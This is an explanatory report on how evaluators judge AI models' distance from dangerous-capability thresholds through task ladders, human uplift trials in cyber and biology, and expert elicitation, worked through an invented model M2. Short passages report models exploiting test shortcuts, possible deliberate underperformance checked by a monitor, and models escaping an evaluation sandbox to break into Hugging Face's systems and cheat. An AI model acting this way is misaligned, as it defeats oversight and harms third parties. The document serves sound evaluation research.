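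Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 challenges on one rung and none of 13 on a harder one, which places it between the two rungs but doesn't measure how far apart they are. The zero is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a model able to solve a fifth of all such challenges would still fail 13 in a row about one time in 18. The score of 11 put Gemini 3 Pro over Google's alert threshold, and the zero supported Google's judgement that the model was below the capability threshold. A later model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, has also reached the alert threshold, according to ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*, which records what Google states in the model card.

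### Steps of unequal size

The numbers on a ladder rank tasks by difficulty, but the steps between them may not be equal. Lewis argues that the same is true of all measures of AI capability. A higher score is evidence that one model is better than another, but not of how much better, because a small difference in score could reflect a large difference in ability, or the reverse.

Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of 228 tasks in METR's data from the results of 26 AI models, then compared it with the time the tasks take people. For tasks that take between two and 30 minutes, difficulty hardly rose with time. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian propose publishing horizons together with the curve that converts human time to difficulty, so that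 readers can see which gains are large.

In the same check on M2, the log odds of success fall by between 1.6 and 1.8 per level up to level 4, then by 2.6 from level 4 to level 5, so level 5 may be further off than its number implies. But M2's 1% success rate at level 5 comes from only two successful runs, and two more would remove most of the difference. Results from a single model also can't show whether a level is hard for every model or only for that one. Until the team has tested more models, it cannot assume that each level on the way to level 5 will take as much effort as each level gained from M1 to M2.

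### Models that reach the top

To place a model on the ladder, evaluators need some tasks it can do and some it cannot, as the newsletter Understanding AI explains in discussing METR's results. When a model solves almost every task, the ladder is saturated and gives only a lower bound on the model's ability. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR now marks every measurement above 16 hours as unreliable.

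The figures near the top of the ladder also depend more on how analysts process the data. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR reports that correcting one modelling mistake cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of older models by less.

Saturation removes an argument that developers have relied on, that a model must be safe because it scores badly, but it doesn't show that the model is dangerous. Lawrence Chan of METR described this reliance in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* and said the field was "not at all" ready to do without the argument.

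The obvious remedy is to add harder tasks, preferably before models can solve the existing ones, as Google DeepMind did with its second set of challenges. OpenAI rebuilt an existing test, ExploitBench, with software flaws from the previous three months. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original and 39.0% on the new version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Some of that drop may be because the flaws were newer rather than harder, since the older ones may have been in the model's training data.

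Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes challenges that use real software as the target. They have no planted flaw and no known solution, so their difficulty doesn't depend on what a test designer could think of. Every run starts from the same configuration and has the same objective, which keeps the results comparable between models.

Harder tasks take a long time to make, and models improve in the meantime. In a reply to the post *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a METR researcher said that one new set of long tasks seemed to have become partly saturated while its makers were still developing it. METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), a November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. In one of these tasks, a model has to design a new AI evaluation. METR's staff found none of the models' designs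 useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Such tasks leave models room to improve, but people have to score them, which brings back the disagreements that automatic scoring avoids.

### A weak skill behind a good average

An attack can require several skills at once, and a model's average score can hide the one it lacks. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular reports that the model succeeded at 100% of its tasks in simulated network attack, 100% in finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52% in evasion (avoiding detection). GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 94%, 85% and 51%. The average of the three scores rose from about 77% to 84%, while evasion barely changed. The newer model is therefore much less of an advance than the average suggests for attacks that fail as soon as a defender notices them.

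Irregular's remedy is to give each threat model one or more sets of minimum requirements, with a level for each skill. An AI model poses the risk if it meets every requirement in any one set. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) recommends a similar approach, called a bottleneck assessment. Experts identify the abilities whose absence currently prevents the harm, and evaluators test for those. But if the experts overlook a way around a bottleneck, the assessment will make the model look safer than it is.

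How much a missing skill matters also depends on who is attacking. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, Carter Musheno points out that attackers start with different expertise, money and equipment, and that AI matters where it supplies what they lack. GPT-6 Astra's 52% would not hold back an experienced intruder who already knows how to avoid detection, but the same weakness could stop the untrained person in M2's threat model. The team should therefore report each skill separately beside the overall figure of 2.86.

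### Why the score is a minimum

A model that completes a task without cheating can do it, but one that fails might still succeed with better instructions, tools or computing limits, which an attacker might supply. Capability elicitation reduces the gap between what a model does in a test and what it could do. METR first tries a model on a small separate set of tasks, where its staff choose suitable software tools and fix failures unrelated to ability. They then run the main test and check that the model had enough tokens to finish. The Frontier Model Forum also advises evaluators to distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that refuses to, and AISI switched off the OpenAI models' cyber safeguards before testing them on Zero Energy.

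Even skilled testers can reach different results with the same model. Irregular saw no successful attack by GPT-6 Astra on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI tested the model on hardened targets and placed it at the Critical level. The two may have meant different things by "hardened", but an evaluator with only Irregular's result would have placed the model lower.

A model might also recognise that it is being tested and do badly on purpose, which better tools would not fix. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it used another AI system to review the model's written reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. METR concluded in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that this was unlikely. METR also had OpenAI answer a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading. Both checks are limited because a model may not write down everything that affects its answer, and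 a developer may not answer the checklist candidly.

Cheating, by contrast, makes a score too high. Gemini 3 Pro found unintended shortcuts in two of the 11 hard challenges it solved, and Google DeepMind counted those two solutions only after its experts had read the records and judged that the model could probably have solved both challenges properly. Musheno describes a far more serious case, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Models in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat. METR uses both software and human reviewers to look for cheating before it calculates a horizon.

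Evaluators can treat a score as a minimum only after such checks. For M2, this means the model is at level 2.86 or higher, and so at most 2.14 levels below the anchor, ignoring sampling error.

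## Using human trials to find where significant uplift begins

Anchoring the threshold at level 5 is still a guess, and M2's score cannot confirm it, because the score measures what the model does alone and the threshold concerns what untrained people achieve with it. Some of them would manage the attack without any model. Others would misunderstand good advice, follow bad advice or get stuck on a step that the ladder leaves out.

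This gap can be large in biology. In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 beat 94% of virology experts at troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post for METR (2026). But when researchers gave novices the leading models that summer, the models did not significantly change how many finished a set of laboratory tasks. In an uplift trial, evaluators watch real people and compare the model with the easiest alternative, the internet. Anthropic has argued that evaluators should do both, because this gap means a quiz is not enough.

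### The trial for M2

In the invented example, the team recruits 80 untrained adults and randomly assigns 40 to use M2 and the internet and 40 to use the internet alone. The assignment is random because keen users of AI might otherwise choose M2, and they might also be better with computers. Everyone then attempts the attack on the practice hospital network. The judges don't know who had M2, so their expectations cannot affect the scores.

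Six of the 40 people without M2 succeed (15%), as do 14 of the 40 with it (35%). The uplift ratio is 35 / 15 ≈ 2.3. The threshold is a ratio of 3, which M2 would have reached with four more successes in the group that used it.

With groups this small, four successes could easily be luck. Statisticians work out the uncertainty of a ratio on a logarithmic scale, where the standard error is

√(1/14 − 1/40 + 1/6 − 1/40) ≈ 0.43

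The natural logarithm of 2.33 is 0.85. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back gives a 95% interval from about 1.0 to 5.5. The data are therefore consistent with a model that makes no difference and with one that multiplies success by five. The interval includes the threshold of 3, so the trial does not show whether M2 is above or below it. From the trial alone, the team would put the chance that the true ratio is above 3 at about 28%, compared with the 10% it started from.

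Whether M2 crosses the line also depends on the measure. M2 raises the success rate by 20 percentage points and multiplies the odds of success by (14/26) / (6/34) ≈ 3.05. Someone who took "three times as often" to mean three times the odds would conclude that M2 had just crossed the line. The team's definition refers to success rates, though, and M2 multiplies the success rate by 2.3.

A larger trial would narrow the interval. Suppose the true rates are 15% and 35%, and the team wants an 80% chance of getting a 95% interval that lies wholly below 3. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

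7.84 × (0.65/0.35 + 0.85/0.15) / (ln(3/2.33))² ≈ 930

where 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², the allowance for both of those percentages. That is nearly 1,900 people in all. If the true ratio were 1.5, about 150 per group would do, because the model would be further from the line. A trial is thus cheapest when the answer is least in doubt. Rare success is expensive as well: with a baseline of 5% instead of 15%, the team would need about 3,300 people per group to tell 2.33 from 3.

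The result also suggests that the level 5 anchor may be too high. The team had assumed that a model would need to reach level 5 to triple people's success, but its best estimate is that M2, at level 2.86, already more than doubles it. However, a true ratio of 1.2 would also fit the data and would leave level 5 plausible. Running the same trial with M1 would give a second data point and a first idea of how fast uplift rises from level to level. Until then, the team is keeping level 5 as a provisional anchor, with less confidence than before.

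### Trials of planning

Trials so far have mostly asked people to write about a task, which is cheaper and safer than asking them to carry it out. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic was the only one of seven leading developers that had reported a human uplift trial by July 2025.

Anthropic described that trial in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the report it published with the model. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The internet-only group averaged 25%, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic calculated an uplift of 1.70 for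 Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4.

Unusually, Anthropic had quantified its judgement of risk. An uplift of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable, and 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was therefore within the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it too close to the limit to rule out that the model had reached the threshold, and released it with stronger safeguards.

The small size of the groups supports that caution. Anthropic gives averages of 25% ± 13% for the internet group and 63% ± 13% for the Opus 4 group. Even on the most favourable reading, where the 13 points describe only the spread between individuals, groups of nine would give an interval of roughly 1.8 to 3.6 for the ratio of the averages, with the tolerable limit of 2.8 well inside it.

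If 100% is the highest possible score, no model could have reached the upper limit of 5 in this trial, because the internet group averaged 25% and a perfect plan would have scored only four times that. Anthropic named an alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was also impossible, because it would have required a score of at least 105%.

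The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a larger figure, from a study in which non-experts wrote laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those with frontier models as for those using only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9).

That figure is a ratio of odds, so it is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 2.53, which is a ratio of average scores, or with M2's threshold, which is a ratio of success rates. The ratio of success rates implied by 4.7 times the odds depends on how often the internet group succeeded. If 20% of that group had written a feasible protocol, 54% of the other group would have done so, a ratio of 2.7. If 50% had, the other group's rate would be 82%, a ratio of 1.6.

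*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers a broader set of computer-based tests, from multiple-choice questions to programming. Its 57 participants were biology novices, and those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices did not draw on the models' full ability.

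Later models have improved the plans further. *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that plans made with that model averaged 4.3 critical failures, against 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6. No plan combined high uplift with a good chance of success. Every participant's plan in the Opus 4 trial had also contained critical failures. A model can therefore raise the average score a great deal before anyone produces a plan that would work.

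### A trial in the laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested hands-on laboratory work directly. Active Site, a research organisation, gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts to work on five tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that block dangerous requests. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked.

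The researchers registered their main outcome before the trial began. Two couriers who took no part in the scoring collected both groups' samples and mixed them together, so the assessors could not tell whose work they were judging. People who dropped out counted as not finishing.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%), a ratio of 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62). The models seemed to help with parts of the work. 68.8% of the AI group succeeded at keeping cells alive, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

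To use this partial evidence, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI help multiplies success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They designed this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than the main result.

The trial found no significant difference, but the results still limit how large the uplift is likely to be, because both ranges end at 2.62. If the threshold were a tripling of success, as in M2's case, these results would put the mid-2025 models below it, at least for these tasks and these people. They would not settle whether the models had reached a threshold of 2. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a larger, fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the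 trial with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro cites preliminary results from this same laboratory trial, but attributes it to Panoplia Laboratories, Active Site's former name. The Frontier Model Forum coordinated the trial and helped to fund it. Counting the Panoplia and Active Site results as separate trials would overstate the evidence.

### Why a good plan can give the wrong distance

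The four results below come from tests of models released within about a year of each other, and they point in different directions.

| Trial | What people had to do | What the ratio compares | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Write an acquisition plan | Average scores | 2.53 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Write a laboratory protocol | Odds of a feasible protocol | 4.7 (2.8 to 7.9) |
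| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | Answer questions and write programs | Accuracy | 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Hong and colleagues | Complete three laboratory tasks | Success rates | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

An evaluator would place the models close to or past a threshold for helping novices based on the written tests alone, but well short of it based on the laboratory trial alone.

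Low overall success rates explain part of the difference. As in the earlier example of a four-step attack, a large gain at the planning stage adds few overall successes if most people fail at later stages, so a trial can easily miss it. If a model raised overall success fourfold, from 0.5% to 2%, a trial would need more than 800 people per group to detect that the model helped at all.

That cannot be the full explanation, because the laboratory interval ends at 2.62. If the fourfold advantage had carried over to laboratory work, the trial would probably have shown a higher ratio. The advantage may have shrunk with time. People in Anthropic's trial had only two days to plan, so a model that finds and organises information quickly helped a lot, whereas over eight weeks people with a search engine can catch up. Novices who get through planning only with a model's help may also be less able to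 do the laboratory work than those who planned unaided.

A common explanation is tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by practice and cannot easily get from text. Consistent with this, both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. If a lack of hands-on skill is the obstacle, later models would be little closer to the threshold even if they gave better advice.

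Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found evidence against relying on that explanation. With colleagues at the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND, they reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. One task began with a design choice that could be made entirely on a computer. The original coding implied that 56 people in the AI group had chosen correctly and that only 12 of them (21%) went on to succeed. According to the notebooks, only 29 had used a design and method that could have worked, which makes the success rate 41%.

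Many of the failures that seemed to show a lack of skill were thus due to poor planning, and the models' wrong advice contributed to them. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. They also acknowledge that people who chose wrongly might have failed at the bench anyway, so the success rate at the practical step could have been at most 41%.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and argues that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. If they are right, the gap between planning and execution could close quickly as advice improves. The 2025 trial can't settle this because its participants had both poor advice and little practice. A trial that gave some novices a correct plan from the start would separate the effects of the two.

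### Small samples, safe tasks and old models

The laboratory trial was too small given how few participants succeeded. Its designers had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. At the lower rate that actually occurred, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. Recruiting more people is one remedy, but running a pilot large enough to estimate the baseline rate would cost less. Scoring intermediate steps also provides more information about each participant, although a model that helps people reach step six of ten does not necessarily make them more likely to finish.

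Any safe task leaves out something a real attacker would face. Active Site provided the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, which made success easier than it would be for a real attacker. But its rules barred participants from studying between sessions or asking other people for help, which made success harder. Evaluators cannot remove such differences, but they can state before the trial how each one will probably bias the result. If the task is easier than a real attack, a developer could then treat a low ratio as stronger reassurance about the absolute success rate than about the uplift.

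Volunteers may also be less determined than attackers. Those in the laboratory trial had some motivation, since they earned an hourly wage and a completion bonus, and they attended 37 of 39 sessions on average. More determination would probably raise success in both groups, but it would change the ratio between their success rates only if determined people gain more or less from the model than others do.

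The evidence is mixed on whether using a model more helps novices succeed. The UK AI Security Institute reports from internal studies that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who interacted with it more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues looked for such a link in the cell task and found none. Even a clear link would not show that the questions caused the success, because skilled or persistent people may also ask more questions.

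A more serious concern is how well people use the model. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine. A trial measures the model and its users together, as the post for METR points out, and people may get better at using the model even if the model doesn't improve. Longer training, or a third group of expert AI users, would show how much of the model's ability the novices didn't use.

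The hardest limit to overcome is the time a trial takes. Developers released four new frontier models while the laboratory trial was running, and its full results appeared in February 2026, six months after it ended. Google DeepMind used the preliminary results in judging Gemini 3 Pro, although they concerned Gemini 2.5 Pro. By 2026 Anthropic had concluded from its capability assessments that a newer model, Fable 5, could give a malicious actor significant uplift in biology. A null result from mid-2025 is weak evidence against that conclusion.

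The METR post, by a co-author of the trial, proposes running such trials about every six months, separately from product releases. Each trial would show how much uplift corresponds to a given score on quick tests, which developers could then run on every model between trials. The original trial cost $1.9 million, mostly in fixed costs, so adding another model would cost relatively little. Finding people who can run a trial is a bigger obstacle than the cost. The proposal also assumes that a developer can tighten safeguards after release if a trial shows significant uplift, which is not possible once anyone can download the model.

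Shorter trials are another way to keep up with new models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot from November in which participants had eight hours of working time to make an AI training program run faster. METR randomly gave them either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

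That result concerns current models and the kind of work that matters for thresholds on automated AI research. But both groups had AI help, so the 1.8-fold speed-up is relative to working with Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 itself made people 1.5 times as fast as working without AI, the full speed-up would be 1.5 × 1.8 = 2.7. A developer whose threshold uses a baseline without AI would also have to measure how much Opus 4.6 speeds people up over that baseline.

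## Asking experts where the threshold lies and how near a model is

After the trial in the invented example, the uplift ratio could be anywhere from 1.0 to 5.5, and the anchor is probably too high. Further trials would take months, but the developer has to plan its safeguards now, so it can ask people who know how attackers work and where AI models fail. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for collecting and combining specialists' numerical judgements. It is unrelated to capability elicitation, despite the similar name.

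### Three questions to ask separately

"How close is M2 to the threshold?" is a poor question. An expert who answers "very close" could mean that the threshold is low, that M2 is better than its test scores, or that a stronger model will arrive soon. The team gets more usable answers from three narrower questions:

- **The anchor.** What level on the task ladder would a model have to reach to meet the threshold's definition?
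- **The crossing.** How probable is it that M2 already meets the definition?
- **The date.** By when is there a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance that the developer will have a model that meets it?

A hospital's network administrator may understand the anchor well but be unable to estimate the date, which depends on trends in AI development. Estimating the probability that a model crosses the threshold also requires some knowledge of what the tests miss.

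Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes CoBench, one of the company's own tests. The model gets a past snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs and internal messages, and must find the causes of real problems that engineers solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and potentially much more. A score below 85% is therefore evidence that a model cannot replace them, but a higher score would not show that it can.

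### Collecting the estimates

The best-known procedure is the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s. Experts answer alone, see the others' answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, used a variant called IDEA, short for "Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate". It works like this:

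1. The organiser writes a question that everyone will read the same way, and gives all the experts the same evidence.
2. Each expert writes down an estimate, a range and the reasons for them before hearing anyone else's, so that the first or most senior speaker cannot sway the rest.
3. The experts compare answers and discuss them. They share evidence and clear up ambiguous wording, but they don't have to agree.
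4. Each expert privately gives a second estimate.
5. The organiser combines the second estimates with a formula.

The discussion can catch large misunderstandings. In the study by Murray's group, attackers had a 25% chance of success without AI. One expert estimated a 75% chance with help from a model that could solve only the easiest task, then lowered the estimate to 30% after the discussion.

### Five experts on M2

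The team recruits five experts and shows them the threshold's definition, the ladder results and the trial. Their combined estimate puts the anchor at level 4.0, with an 80% chance that it lies between 3.5 and 4.5. They place it below the team's original guess of 5 mainly because M2, which is at level 2.86, seems to have more than doubled people's success. The estimated distance from M2 to the anchor falls from 2.14 levels to 4.0 − 2.86 = 1.14, although M2 itself hasn't changed.

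The five experts put the probability that M2 has already crossed the threshold at 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 60%. There are several ways to pool these answers.

- The mean is 25%.
- The median, or middle answer, is 20%.
- The geometric mean of odds is also about 20%. The odds are 0.053, 0.111, 0.25, 0.429 and 1.5. The fifth root of their product is 0.248, and 0.248 / 1.248 ≈ 20%.

The expert who said 60% pulls the mean up. The geometric mean of odds is more sensitive to answers near zero or 100%. If the most sceptical expert had said 0.1% instead of 5%, the geometric mean would have dropped to 10%, while the mean would have dropped only to 24% and the median would not have changed. A developer that had promised to act at 25% would have to act if it used the mean, but not if it used either of the others, so it should choose the formula before it sees the answers. M2's team had chosen the median,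 so it reports 20%, along with the full range from 5% to 60%.

Averaging experts' answers can also produce a view that none of them holds. When Anthropic asked outside specialists to rate Mythos 5.1's help with weapons scenarios from 0 to 4, two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, which corresponds to a 3. A third gave it 0, meaning no useful information beyond textbooks or a simple web search. The average is 2, which none of them chose. The organiser would learn more from finding out what the third chemist asked the model to do than from the average.

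### Why 20% is more than the ladder suggests

The ladder alone suggests that M2 is very unlikely to have crossed the threshold. M2's position has a standard error of about 0.25 levels. If the uncertainty about the anchor follows a bell curve, an 80% range of half a level either way means a standard deviation of 0.39. The two combine to √(0.25² + 0.39²) ≈ 0.46 levels. The gap of 1.14 levels is about 2.5 times that, so the chance that M2 is past the threshold is less than 1%.

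That calculation assumes that the testers elicited M2's full ability and that the ladder tests every skill an attacker needs. The experts doubt both assumptions. A patient attacker might build better tools than the testers had time to build. The ladder also has no tasks that require talking a hospital employee into giving up a password, and M2 may be better at that than at breaking into machines.

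Suppose better tools would raise M2 by half a level, with a standard deviation of half a level, and the missing tasks add uncertainty with the same standard deviation. The gap then shrinks to 0.64 levels, the overall standard deviation grows to √(0.46² + 0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.84, and the chance of a crossing rises to about 22%. So most of the experts' 20% comes from doubts about the tests, and running the same tests again would not reduce those doubts.

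### From benchmark scores to the chance of an attack

Murray's group, most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, tried in a pilot to connect a ladder to harm. The pilot covered one step of an attack on a large company, in which criminals who have already got in through a deceptive email must create and install working malware. Professional forecasters had estimated that the criminals would have a 25% chance of succeeding at this step without AI.

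The researchers used Cybench as their scale of difficulty. It is a set of 40 hacking challenges, each listed with the time the fastest human team needed. They picked five, ranging from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, they asked the experts how likely the criminals were to succeed if that was the hardest task their model could solve. They invited twenty people, and seven answered every question in a two-hour online workshop. They discarded answers from two who had misread the question.

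The experts estimated that the models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest Cybench tasks would raise it to between 40% and 65%. If the threshold were a tripling of the chance of success, as it is for M2, it would be 75%. No Cybench score would then be enough to indicate that a model had crossed the threshold, because even the highest estimate for a model that solves the hardest tasks is below 75%.

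The experts worked in two groups, which reached different views. One thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that solves hard challenges would help them a lot. The other thought that solving neat, isolated puzzles is weak evidence of how well a model would handle the messy work of making malware. Either group alone would have seemed more certain than the panel as a whole. The researchers concluded that more challenges of this kind would not help, and that evaluators should measure the steps of an attack more directly, for instance in uplift trials.

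Later in the year, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to nine kinds of attack. Its risk models multiply four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. If an AI model raises the chance of success from 25% to 35%, expected damage rises 1.4 times. If it also lets each attacker try twice as often, expected damage rises 2.8 times, so a trial that measures only success rates would miss more than three-quarters of the increase.

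Nine experts gave two rounds of estimates for one of the nine attacks. They gave a best guess and a confidence interval for each factor at several levels of capability, following the companion paper *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). They disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. They also disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder, so their estimates were least reliable for the most capable models, which are closest to a threshold.

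The researchers used AI models to simulate experts for the other attacks. The simulated experts predicted less total risk than the human experts and expressed less uncertainty, and the gap in predicted risk grew with task difficulty. A developer that relied on them would therefore tend to judge its models to be further from the threshold than they are. According to the nine risk models, the AI of the time raised the risk for seven of the nine attacks. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

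### Updating an estimate with a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network links variables so that the probabilities for each depend on the variables that influence it. The SaferAI models are Bayesian networks, and Jackson and colleagues propose such networks as a basis for cyber thresholds. In their phishing case study, the variables include how realistic a model's messages are, how well it tailors them to the victim, how many it can send and how good the defences are. Test results, incident data and expert estimates can all set the probabilities. When a new result changes one of them, the network recalculates the rest. Jackson and colleagues present this as a method and do not propose a definitive threshold.

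M2's team can use a network with only two variables: whether M2 is over the line, and whether two more weeks of capability elicitation improve its score. Suppose the experts think there is an 80% chance of no improvement if M2 is below the line, but only a 40% chance if it is above. Starting from 20%, a result of no improvement would lower the probability of a crossing to

(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 11%

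and an improvement would raise it to (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 43%. Two weeks of work could therefore change the estimate a lot, and the team can see that before deciding whether to do it.

In the interviews behind its cyber tests, Google DeepMind asked its specialists to estimate what each phase of an attack costs. This was an easier kind of question because they could answer it from experience, without imagining a future model. Such estimates can show that a model has not crossed certain thresholds. Magic's threshold, for example, includes a tenfold cut in the cost of breaking critical infrastructure. If one phase makes up 15% of the cost and a model cannot help with it, the total cannot fall to the required 10%, however much the model helps with the other phases.

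### Checking forecasts against events

The Brier score is a common measure of accuracy. It is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. If M2 turns out to be over the threshold, the expert who said 60% scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 and the one who said 5% scores about 0.90. If it is not, they score 0.36 and 0.0025. A score on one question cannot show whether an expert was skilled or lucky, and we may never learn for certain whether a model was over the threshold, so organisers can also ask about events that will soon have a clear outcome, such as the result of a trial already under way.

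The Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters to predict the results of the eight-week laboratory trial of novices. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet-only group to complete the three core tasks, and 27% of the group with AI models. The actual figures were 7% and 5%. Superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, were more accurate than the specialists in biosecurity and virology.

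The institute's larger study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models gained certain abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Over ten years, these yearly risks compound to about 3% and about 14%.

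Most of the experts expected models to match such a team only after 2030. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. The comparison is inexact because a top team should beat the average individual, but the forecast was probably about five years too late. The experts who made it knew biology, since 78% had doctorates, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, but predicting AI progress is a different skill.

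Models did well on a written test sooner than experts predicted in one study, but helped people in a laboratory less than experts predicted in the other. Because these errors run in opposite directions, a developer cannot correct such forecasts by shifting them all the same way. The error about the test date also doesn't invalidate the estimate that risk would rise fivefold, because experts gave that estimate in answer to a separate question.

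Google DeepMind's 2024 paper on dangerous capabilities, by Phuong and colleagues, also included professional forecasters' predictions of when models would do well on the company's tests. The median dates ranged from 2025 to 2029, depending on the ability. The company has since changed its cyber tests, so nobody can score that forecast exactly. But Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 professional-level challenges in the newer set by November 2025, which fits the early end of the range.

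### Developers' surveys of their own staff

For thresholds on automated AI research, the people with the most relevant experience often work for the developer. In February 2026, with most of its automated tests saturated, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several faults in the survey.

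The most important question was whether the model could do so within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest option was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so people who thought the chance was 45% had to choose the same answer as people who thought it was 1%. The survey also referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see", which may have encouraged low answers.

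Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. Following up only with people who gave high answers can lower the result but not raise it. METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an option for a chance below 1%. It agreed that the risk was very low, but based that conclusion on other evidence.

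In April, Anthropic surveyed 18 employees about Claude Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it talked to the respondents, but it did not follow up with them this time. Those five out of 18 are close to the five out of 16 who initially gave a high answer for Opus 4.6, even though Mythos Preview was much more capable, so surveys this small cannot track a model's approach to a threshold.

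Employees may also misjudge how much a model helps them. Technical staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they were without AI, while Anthropic estimated that it sped up overall progress by less than a factor of two. METR suspects that the productivity figure was too high. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had worked 19% more slowly.

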